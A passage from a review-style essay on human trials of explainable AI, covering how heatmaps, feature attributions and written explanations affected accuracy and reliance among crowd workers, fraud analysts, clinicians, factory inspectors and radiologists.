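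Since the harm reappeared without the guessing step, anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results, but the notice would also have helped if people had found the formula persuasive. Reading that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 gives someone a reason to accept the price, which the notice then leads her to doubt. The notice also worked less clearly on the smaller apartment, where the gap seems to have shrunk by about half, judging by the test statistics (t went from −3.51 to −1.64).

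The researchers themselves had found the flaw by reading the formula, so they knew what sort of apartment would expose it. Transparency can therefore help someone auditing a model while distracting someone who is trying to price an apartment. The researchers suggest that designers flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and hide the model's internals until someone asks to see them.

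### True, misleading and random heatmaps

The formula in the apartment trial described the model exactly, so the trial could not show how much an explanation's accuracy matters. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, varied that accuracy directly. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. In the main arms, all participants saw guesses from the same neural network, and some also saw one of three heatmaps.

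The true heatmap came from the network that had made the guess, and it mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. The misleading one came from another network, which the researchers had trained on photographs with backgrounds brightened or darkened according to the person's age. That network had learned to use the background, so its heatmaps often highlighted it as well as the face. The random heatmap put blobs of colour near the edge of the picture, regardless of where the face was.

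Holding the prediction fixed matters because a bad model usually gives both bad explanations and bad predictions. If people trusted such a model less, researchers could not tell whether the explanations or the predictions were the reason.

| What participants saw | Average error in years (95% interval) | How reasonable the explanation seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – |
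| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | – |
| Prediction and true heatmap | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | 5.37 |
| Prediction and misleading heatmap | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | 4.71 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a cartoon robot | 8.0 (7.6 to 8.5) | – |

Seeing the prediction clearly helped, but none of the heatmaps made a significant further difference. People did as well with the robot, which gave no information about how the network worked, as with the true heatmap. The results for the three heatmaps do fall in the expected order, so a small effect is possible. Chu and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of a year, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few months.

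The measure of trust was how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction. Compared with the guesses of people who saw only the prediction, guesses made with the true heatmap were 0.4 years closer to it, and guesses made with the misleading or random heatmap were 0.5 years further away. None of these differences was statistically significant.

At least one participant recognised a bad explanation but trusted the predictions anyway, writing that the network did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was sensible in the trial, because the false heatmaps were unrelated to the quality of the predictions. But the result suggests that a strange heatmap can't be relied on to make users cautious. This matters outside the laboratory, where a heatmap that highlights the wallpaper may be the only visible sign that something is wrong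 with the model.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues got a similar result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, using if-then rules as explanations. Their 300 online workers predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. On the income task, people shown the AI's prediction and a rule did better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people shown only the prediction. On the reoffending task, neither form of help made a significant difference. Of the 200 people who had the AI's predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI.

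### When the person and the model are equally accurate

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that people nearly always did worse than the model in the earlier trials they reviewed. In one result from the apartment research, people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, but the model's error was $200,000. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, even the people who saw explanations scored slightly below the AI's 75%. In trials like these, people can improve simply by deferring to the model more often, and the obvious improvement is to let the model decide alone.

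The effect of matching a person and a model in accuracy is easiest to see in a yes-or-no task. In one of the earlier trials, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. If their mistakes were independent, the model would be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so a person could hardly do better than always accept its answer. If both were instead right 84% of the time, still with independent mistakes, they would disagree on about 27% of cases and each would be right in half of those. Always accepting the model's answer would then give 84% accuracy, while always knowing which of the two to believe would give about 97%. An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad could therefore raise accuracy by up to about 13 points.

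Bansal and colleagues chose their questions so that the AI was about as accurate as unaided people had been in pilot studies. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other, and the AI was right 84% of the time in each. In the third, workers answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. In the review tasks, workers earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

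The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the logic questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also supported its second choice.

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, against 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any task. For example, people scored 88% on beer reviews when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted.

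This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its advice more readily either way. When an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy on the questions it gets right offsets a loss of about five points on the ones it gets wrong.

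The book reviews were an exception, because the explanation improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most of the reviews the AI misjudged were easy for people working alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that a few obvious mistakes taught participants to be careful.

They also tried showing people arguments for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Those who doubted the AI's answer still had to work out the right answer to a hard logic question.

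*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examined the logic questions and found that participants lost little by relying on the AI too much or too little overall. This casts doubt on whether too much trust was the main problem. On this reading, a general warning to trust the AI less would achieve little, and people mainly need help to tell which of its answers are wrong.

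Not every explanation makes people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with an explanation based on input features, and 70.9% with an explanation that predicted what would happen.

### What paid online participants can show

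The main trials used a linear formula, an image network and a small language model, all now obsolete. A modern system would make far fewer mistakes on some of these tasks. But the findings concern how people use explanations, which researchers still test in much the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, using AI advice that came with or without an explanation.

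A bigger limitation is that all the main trials used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. Using laypeople allows a trial to have more arms. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested explanations on experts in skin disease and on laypeople playing blackjack. It split the experts into only two groups but the laypeople into eight, some of which got no explanation. Using laypeople also let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues follow each surprising result with another experiment on hundreds of new people, which would hardly have been possible with estate agents.

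Crowd workers may also ignore explanations because, as *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns, they often want to finish quickly for the money. In the apartment experiments they earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 however good their estimates were, so what looks like information overload may partly be reluctance to do extra reading for no extra money. Pay can't account for all the disappointing results, though. Chu and colleagues doubled the pay of their top performers and Bansal and colleagues paid for every correct answer, and neither team found a significant gain from explanations.

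Professionals also know more, so an estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms whatever else was on the screen. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) cites the hypothesis that laypeople lack the domain knowledge to make full use of explanations. If so, these trials understate the benefit of explanations. But expertise can reduce the need for help. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) argues that on specialised language tasks, experts with unlimited time will probably do as well alone as with an AI, and that the AI becomes useful when they are in a hurry.

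The trials are strongest as evidence against general claims, such as the claim that a readable model makes its mistakes easier to catch. In three of the four apartment experiments, the readable model's mistakes were harder to catch. The trials are much weaker evidence of how an explanation will affect fraud analysts, clinicians or factory inspectors, for whom even the direction of the effect could be different. According to *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), novices often depend heavily on AI advice, while experts tend to dismiss it even when this makes their decisions worse. Explanations that merely made advice more persuasive misled Bansal and colleagues' participants when the AI was wrong, but they might improve the decisions of a professional who has been ignoring good advice.

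## Fraud analysts shown explanations of a risk score

Professional fraud analysts know their task better than most online workers know Manhattan apartment prices, so a trial with them can test whether expertise makes explanations useful. Two teams ran such trials at the same online retailer, with the same model and the same three analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reported that seeing the model's score made the analysts less accurate, and that explanations recovered much of the loss. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) changed the trial to resemble the analysts' real job, and found that the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations only slowed them down.

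The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system approves payments that score below 500 and declines those that score above 617. The analysts mostly handle the payments in between, whose scores are inconclusive. For each payment, they can look up the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card or account.

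Both teams tested three feature-attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each tree and credits every change in the prediction to the feature that caused it. Analysts saw all three in the same format, with the six features that contributed most shown in red if they raised the risk score and in green if they lowered it.

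### Accuracy on a half-fraudulent sample

Jesus and colleagues had analysts judge 200 payments from the payment data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 300 with each kind of explanation added. The analysts could only accept or decline each payment. The researchers picked the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

| Jesus and colleagues' results | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments declined | Seconds per payment |
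|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 |

With the score but without explanations, analysts decided faster but were only about as accurate as chance. Explanations raised their accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations slightly improve on the score alone but leave analysts less accurate than they are with only the data.

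The evidence for this recovery is weak. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, the 2024 conference version of Amarasinghe and colleagues' paper, describes the gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that it was not. Only the initial drop in accuracy was significant in their test, with p = 0.08 against a lenient threshold of 0.10.

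Part of the drop in accuracy came from the score arm having more frauds. Frauds made up about 46% of the payments in the data-only arm and 53% in the score arm, calculated from the reported percentages. The analysts approved about three-quarters of payments in both arms, so they were bound to make more mistakes in the arm with more frauds. If half the payments in each arm had been frauds, and the analysts' error rates on frauds and on legitimate payments had stayed the same, their accuracy would have been about 60% and 53%, a gap of seven points instead of eleven.

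### Bringing the trial closer to the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues hold that a trial can establish an explanation's practical usefulness only if it meets four requirements. Participants must do the real task, and the researchers must judge them by what the organisation wants. The data must come from the setting where people will use the tool. The participants must be people who do this work and have the expertise for it. Finally, the trial must be able to isolate what the explanation adds, which requires the right comparison arms, enough cases and a sound analysis.

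Few trials meet all four criteria. In one that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, five anaesthetists predicted which surgical patients would run low on oxygen. The task and the users were real, but the researchers compared doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither, with no prediction-only arm. Jesus and colleagues included that arm, but half the cases in their sample were fraudulent, unlike in the analysts' normal work, and they measured accuracy, which was not what the retailer cared about.

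The new trial used the true fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The trial had seven arms of 500 payments each: data only, data and score, the three kinds of explanation, and two kinds of placebo. After each decision in every arm, the analysts rated their confidence and the information they had. In the earlier trial, they had answered questions only about explanations.

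The study had three analysts, too few to divide among seven arms, so the researchers randomised payments instead. Each analyst worked in every arm, on payments none of them had seen before. The arms ran in a fixed order, starting with data only, then the score, then each explanation in turn.

### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. On a sample with 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts did in any arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore defined percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

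regret = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue

They worked out what each decision is worth as a multiple of the payment's value. Approving a good payment brings in four times its value, because the retailer makes the sale and can expect three times as much again from that customer in future. Declining a good payment costs 0.8 times its value. Half of these customers don't complete the purchase some other way, which costs 0.5, and one in ten never comes back, which costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, since the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. With these numbers,

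regret = (0.8 × good payments declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all good payments)

where each term is a total in dollars.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Without the score, she declines 16 good payments and approves 8 frauds. With it, she declines 10 good payments but still approves 8 frauds.

| Invented example | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes | Regret |
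|---|---|---|---|
| 16 good payments declined, 8 frauds approved | 76% | $3,680 | 10.8% |
| 10 good payments declined, 8 frauds approved | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| 16 good payments declined, 2 frauds approved | 82% | $1,880 | 5.5% |

The score raises the analyst's accuracy by six points but lowers regret by little more than one, because it helps her avoid only the mistakes that cost little. Catching six more frauds instead would have raised her accuracy by the same amount and halved regret. Regret also depends on the size of each payment. Approving one $1,000 fraud costs as much as declining 37 good payments of $100.

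Some of the multiples are rough guesses. For instance, the researchers could not tell from the data how often a customer completes a declined purchase with another card, so they assumed half the time. They tried a range of values for each number, including a cost for approved fraud from one to six times the payment, and found no significant difference in regret between any of the arms.

### What the score and the explanations changed

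The preprint and the conference version give the same results for all seven arms. The last column below is a calculation from their figures.

| Amarasinghe and colleagues' results | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment | Seconds without escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
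| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The score helped in much the same way as in the invented example. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03) because analysts declined 12% of good payments instead of 19%. They caught about the same share of frauds as before, so regret fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

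Analysts also took less time with the score, 51.3 seconds per payment compared with 79.2 without it. But these times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, the researchers' estimate of the extra work it causes. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own decisions were only about six seconds faster. The retailer still benefits from fewer escalations, since a senior colleague's time costs money, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the ten-minute estimate.

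None of the explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed analysts down by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). A few seconds of each increase come from the time penalty for escalating, which analysts did slightly more often, but without the penalty they still took about ten seconds longer. The researchers think the explanations gave analysts more to read but no new information.

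The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. They gave the top confidence rating to 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME produced the most confidence and the highest regret, although its regret did not differ significantly from the others'. The analysts did not escalate fewer payments, though they should have if they had really become more certain.

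The analysts' liking for LIME also varied between trials. In the earlier trial, they rated it worst for helping them decide faster, probably because its explanations were repetitive, with the same feature appearing in about 90% of them.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In one placebo arm, the screen showed six features chosen at random from those the model uses. In the other, the researchers made up features unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, the last two digits of the card number, or whether the amount contained a 4. They coloured each one red or green at random.

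Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations, so there is no sign that the content of the real explanations improved decisions. Analysts appear to have been faster with random features than with TreeSHAP, but only because they escalated less often. Without the escalation penalty, an extra panel added between 4 and 15 seconds, whether or not its content was useful.

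The content of the explanations affected how the analysts felt, but apparently not what they decided. They were less confident with the placebos than with real explanations, and about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the information they got with the placebos as worse than the payment data alone, even though that data was still on the screen.

Obviously silly features make a weak placebo because an experienced analyst can quickly dismiss them. Lukassen and colleagues used a more convincing placebo in a test with language models as readers, giving some of them a fluent explanation written for a different case. Accuracy was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with the wrong one and 45.0% with none, differences well within chance. A fraud trial could do the same by showing analysts the real TreeSHAP output for another payment.

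People's reactions to a placebo explanation can also depend on who they think wrote it. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes one experiment in which placebo explanations increased trust when people believed they came from a human, but not when they believed they came from a machine. In another experiment, on content moderation, empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Fraud analysts who know that a panel comes from software may therefore be harder to reassure with empty content than these studies of human advice suggest.

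### How far the two trials really disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the design changes, above all the realistic fraud rate and the new measure of success. Simply recalculating the earlier trial's results to reflect those two changes does not support this. If its analysts had made mistakes at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The score would still have looked harmful, and explanations would have looked even better. The pattern is similar for regret, which would have been about 12% with the data alone, 14% with the score and 12% with explanations if all payments had the same value.

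So either the analysts behaved differently in the two trials, or chance made it look as though they did. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect few frauds may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. This is plausible, but it would have affected every arm of the earlier trial, not just the score-only arm. Chance is at least as good an explanation. The low accuracy in the score-only arm rests on about 200 decisions by three people, who caught roughly 26 of 104 frauds, and a few more catches would have made the result unremarkable.

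The two trials conflict on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. Neither found a significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and the score with explanations, so they agree more on this than their conclusions imply. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reported a similar result with domain experts who judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct. The experts did not perform significantly better with SHAP explanations, and they continued to rely heavily on the model's confidence score.

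### What might lie behind the null result

The trial may have been too small to detect a useful improvement. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals for the analysts' regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that TreeSHAP's effect on regret could be anywhere from a reduction of 2.4 points to an increase of 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would cut the retailer's losses from wrong decisions by a quarter. Pooling the three explanation methods narrows the range, and the largest reduction in it is about 1.3 points.

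Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of frauds. Regret depends mainly on missed frauds, and each arm contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and around 39% with real explanations. That would be a serious harm if it were real, but chance could produce such a gap. The half-fraudulent sample in the earlier trial was unrealistic, but it gave the researchers more frauds per payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the later trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect, only for decision time. They say they did this because they saw no significant difference in regret, but that is where readers most need to know what the trial could have missed.

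The trial included only three analysts, but they were all the analysts the retailer had. Each worked in every arm, and adjusting for the individual analyst did not change the results. The small number is more of a problem when applying the results elsewhere. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, while another said they carefully checked each one against the data. A trial of three people can't show which habit is typical, or whether a novice would benefit more.

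Randomising payments instead of people is a fair way to compare the arms, but it exposes each analyst to all of them, so what analysts learn in one arm can affect their decisions in the next. The score-only arm came before the explanations, which mostly prevents this carry-over from hiding a benefit of the explanations. However, each analyst had already seen about 300 explanations in the earlier trial, and may have used what they learned about the model from them in the score-only arm. This effect seems unlikely to have been large, because the analysts were experienced users of the system before either trial.

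The fixed order is a bigger problem. Practice should make people faster, so it may account for part of the time saved with the score, but it can't account for the slowdown with explanations, which came later. The slowdown is therefore the more trustworthy finding. Accuracy is harder to interpret because approvals rose from 72% in the data-only arm to 81% with the score and about 86% in the placebo arms at the end. If the analysts became more lenient as the weeks went by, they would have missed more frauds in the later arms whatever the screen showed, and this could have hidden a benefit from explanations. The order also weakens the placebo comparison, because TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last. The researchers suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore the panel.

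The lack of feedback could explain much of these results. At work, analysts regularly hear how they are doing and which payments they got wrong. In the trial they did not, so they couldn't learn when a red feature was a reliable warning. The analyst who checked every explanation expected to become faster after gaining some trust in them. A longer trial with feedback might therefore find less of a slowdown, but it is unclear whether it would also find better decisions.

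The analysts also had fewer payments to get through than in their real job, and one found the experiment much less stressful as a result. The trial may therefore understate the benefit of explanations, because an explanation that directs attention to the right field helps most when an analyst has no time to read the others. But at least some of the analysts seem to have checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would at work, so the trial may also exaggerate how much time explanations add.

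Perhaps the best reason not to extend the result to other settings is that the analysts reviewed only cases where the model was unsure. A payment reaches an analyst because the evidence for and against fraud is mixed, so an explanation of its middling score will often show a mixture of red and green that doesn't help the analyst decide. Explanations might be more useful where the model is confident but wrong. This hardly matters for the retailer, though, because the system decides nearly all the clear cases without an analyst.

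The explanations may also have added little useful information, since they came from payment data that the analysts could already see. Martin and colleagues tested this by training simple models to spot fraud from the same information the analysts had. A model given the payment data and the score had a regret of 9.7%. Adding explanations gave a regret of 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME, but the intervals overlapped too much to establish any improvement. The comparison was noisy because each model learned from only 1,000 payments. It also tested only whether the information was present, not whether a person could use it.

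Martin and colleagues also used the same method with the payment data removed, keeping only the score and six features. Regret barely changed for TreeInterpreter (7.2% instead of 7.1%), but it rose to 15.2% for LIME. An analyst might therefore be able to decide from a short list of features without scrolling through the whole record. In their interviews, the analysts had suggested something similar, with the interface using explanations to gather the important fields in one place. Both fraud trials only added explanations to the existing information, so neither tested whether explanations save time by replacing information.

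## Clinicians and factory inspectors shown visual explanations

Knowing why a patient is at high risk might help an anaesthetist decide what to do. If the patient is taking in too little air with each breath, for example, the anaesthetist can adjust the ventilator. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system built on this idea. It predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, and shows the reasons as a coloured bar. In one illustration, a patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the usual odds. Shallow breaths multiply them by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75.

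Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the patient's risk of hypoxaemia, either before surgery (198 cases) or, during surgery, for the next five minutes (523 moments). Each judged about half the cases with Prescience's help and the rest without it, so nobody judged the same case twice. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops hypoxaemia than to one who does not; guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

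With Prescience, the anaesthetists' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 during it. Prescience alone scored 0.83 and 0.81, so an anaesthetist who ignored the coloured bar and copied the number would have outperformed the group. When the anaesthetists departed from the prediction, they were more likely to be wrong than right. No arm saw the prediction without the explanation, so the trial cannot show whether the explanation helped them accept a good prediction, made no difference, or gave them reasons to depart from it.

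The trial also did not test the original idea, because participants only forecast hypoxaemia and never had to prevent it. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that about 20% of the risk prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls, which is where explanations should be most useful. They call for trials during live operations. Nearly a decade later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside and that there is no standard way to evaluate their explanations.

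### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would also protect patients from bad models. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such a review works in a trial that JAMA published in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray.

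The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw nine cases: two without AI as a baseline, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

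Clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right at baseline. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reports changes from that figure. Each accuracy in brackets below is 73% plus the reported change.

| Jabbour and colleagues' results | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (about 76%) | +4.4 points (about 77%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (about 62%) | −9.1 points (about 64%) |

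Biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by eleven points. Heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. A clinician who noticed the problem and ignored the model would have stayed near 73%, so a fully effective warning would have prevented the entire loss. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

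Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the flaw obvious, with heatmaps that highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and had expected clinicians to notice. Perhaps many didn't know how to interpret a heatmap. They had to work out from coloured vertebrae that the model was using the patient's age, and then discount the number on the screen. Others may not have looked closely, since this was an online survey with no real patient at stake. But the heatmaps don't seem to have made the clinicians' decisions worse, and may have improved them slightly. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues' online workers followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation.

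### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best results for heatmaps come from two pre-registered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had missing, wrong or faulty components. Every worker saw a reference picture of a faultless board, as in their normal work, and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to deviate from a faultless one.

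In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. They too saw either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap. The main outcome in both experiments was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items people caught and the share of good items they passed, so someone who approves everything scores 50%.

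| Senoner and colleagues' results | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
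| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Senoner and colleagues estimated that heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer with heatmaps, whereas explanations slowed the fraud analysts.

The AI alone flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards, but workers who had only the score caught 23 on average. They were probably dismissing some correct warnings because they looked at the board for a few seconds and found nothing wrong. Workers with a heatmap only had to check one spot against the reference picture, which may explain how the heatmaps helped. Nearly three-quarters of these workers had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

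The experiment is much weaker evidence that heatmaps help people catch the AI's mistakes. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong advice, compared with 86.4% for workers without them, a difference of about half a board per worker. They also accepted correct advice on about ten more boards, on average. The difference in overruling was statistically significant, but it could easily depend on which five boards the AI got wrong.

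The radiologists' gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Both groups found the same share of lesions, but the reported averages imply that radiologists with heatmaps raised false alarms on about 23% of healthy X-rays, compared with 32% for those without. When the AI was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those without. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and it again rests on five images. If the difference is real, heatmaps made radiologists more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as a merely persuasive display would. Among the factory workers, heatmaps increased agreement when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

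Senoner and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 points, the same as the difference between Jabbour and colleagues' two arms with the standard model. They suggest that participants in that study trusted the good explanations less because they had also seen biased ones. That is plausible, but Senoner and colleagues' own result is limited because their participants never worked with a model that had learned something badly wrong.

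It's also debatable how much the factory heatmap explained. Senoner and colleagues argue that it added no information "from an AI perspective", because the score was identical in both arms. But the heatmap also showed workers which component looked suspicious, which they couldn't learn from a score of 40 alone. An arrow pointing to the same component might have worked just as well, even if it revealed nothing about how the AI had reached its score. The trial didn't test an arrow or a misplaced heatmap. These omissions hardly matter to a factory that wants fewer faulty boards, but they matter when the result is cited as evidence that people benefit from understanding a model's reasoning.

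### Written explanations compared with heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with less specialised readers and a much less accurate AI. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time.

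Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions presented in random order: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one kind of explanation would not affect how they treated the next.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The fluent medical prose seems to have persuaded them, as they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had the text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

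In a survey afterwards, they also ranked the AI with written explanations first and the one with heatmaps last, below the one with no explanations. They thought the heatmap AI was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had also preferred the less helpful explanation.

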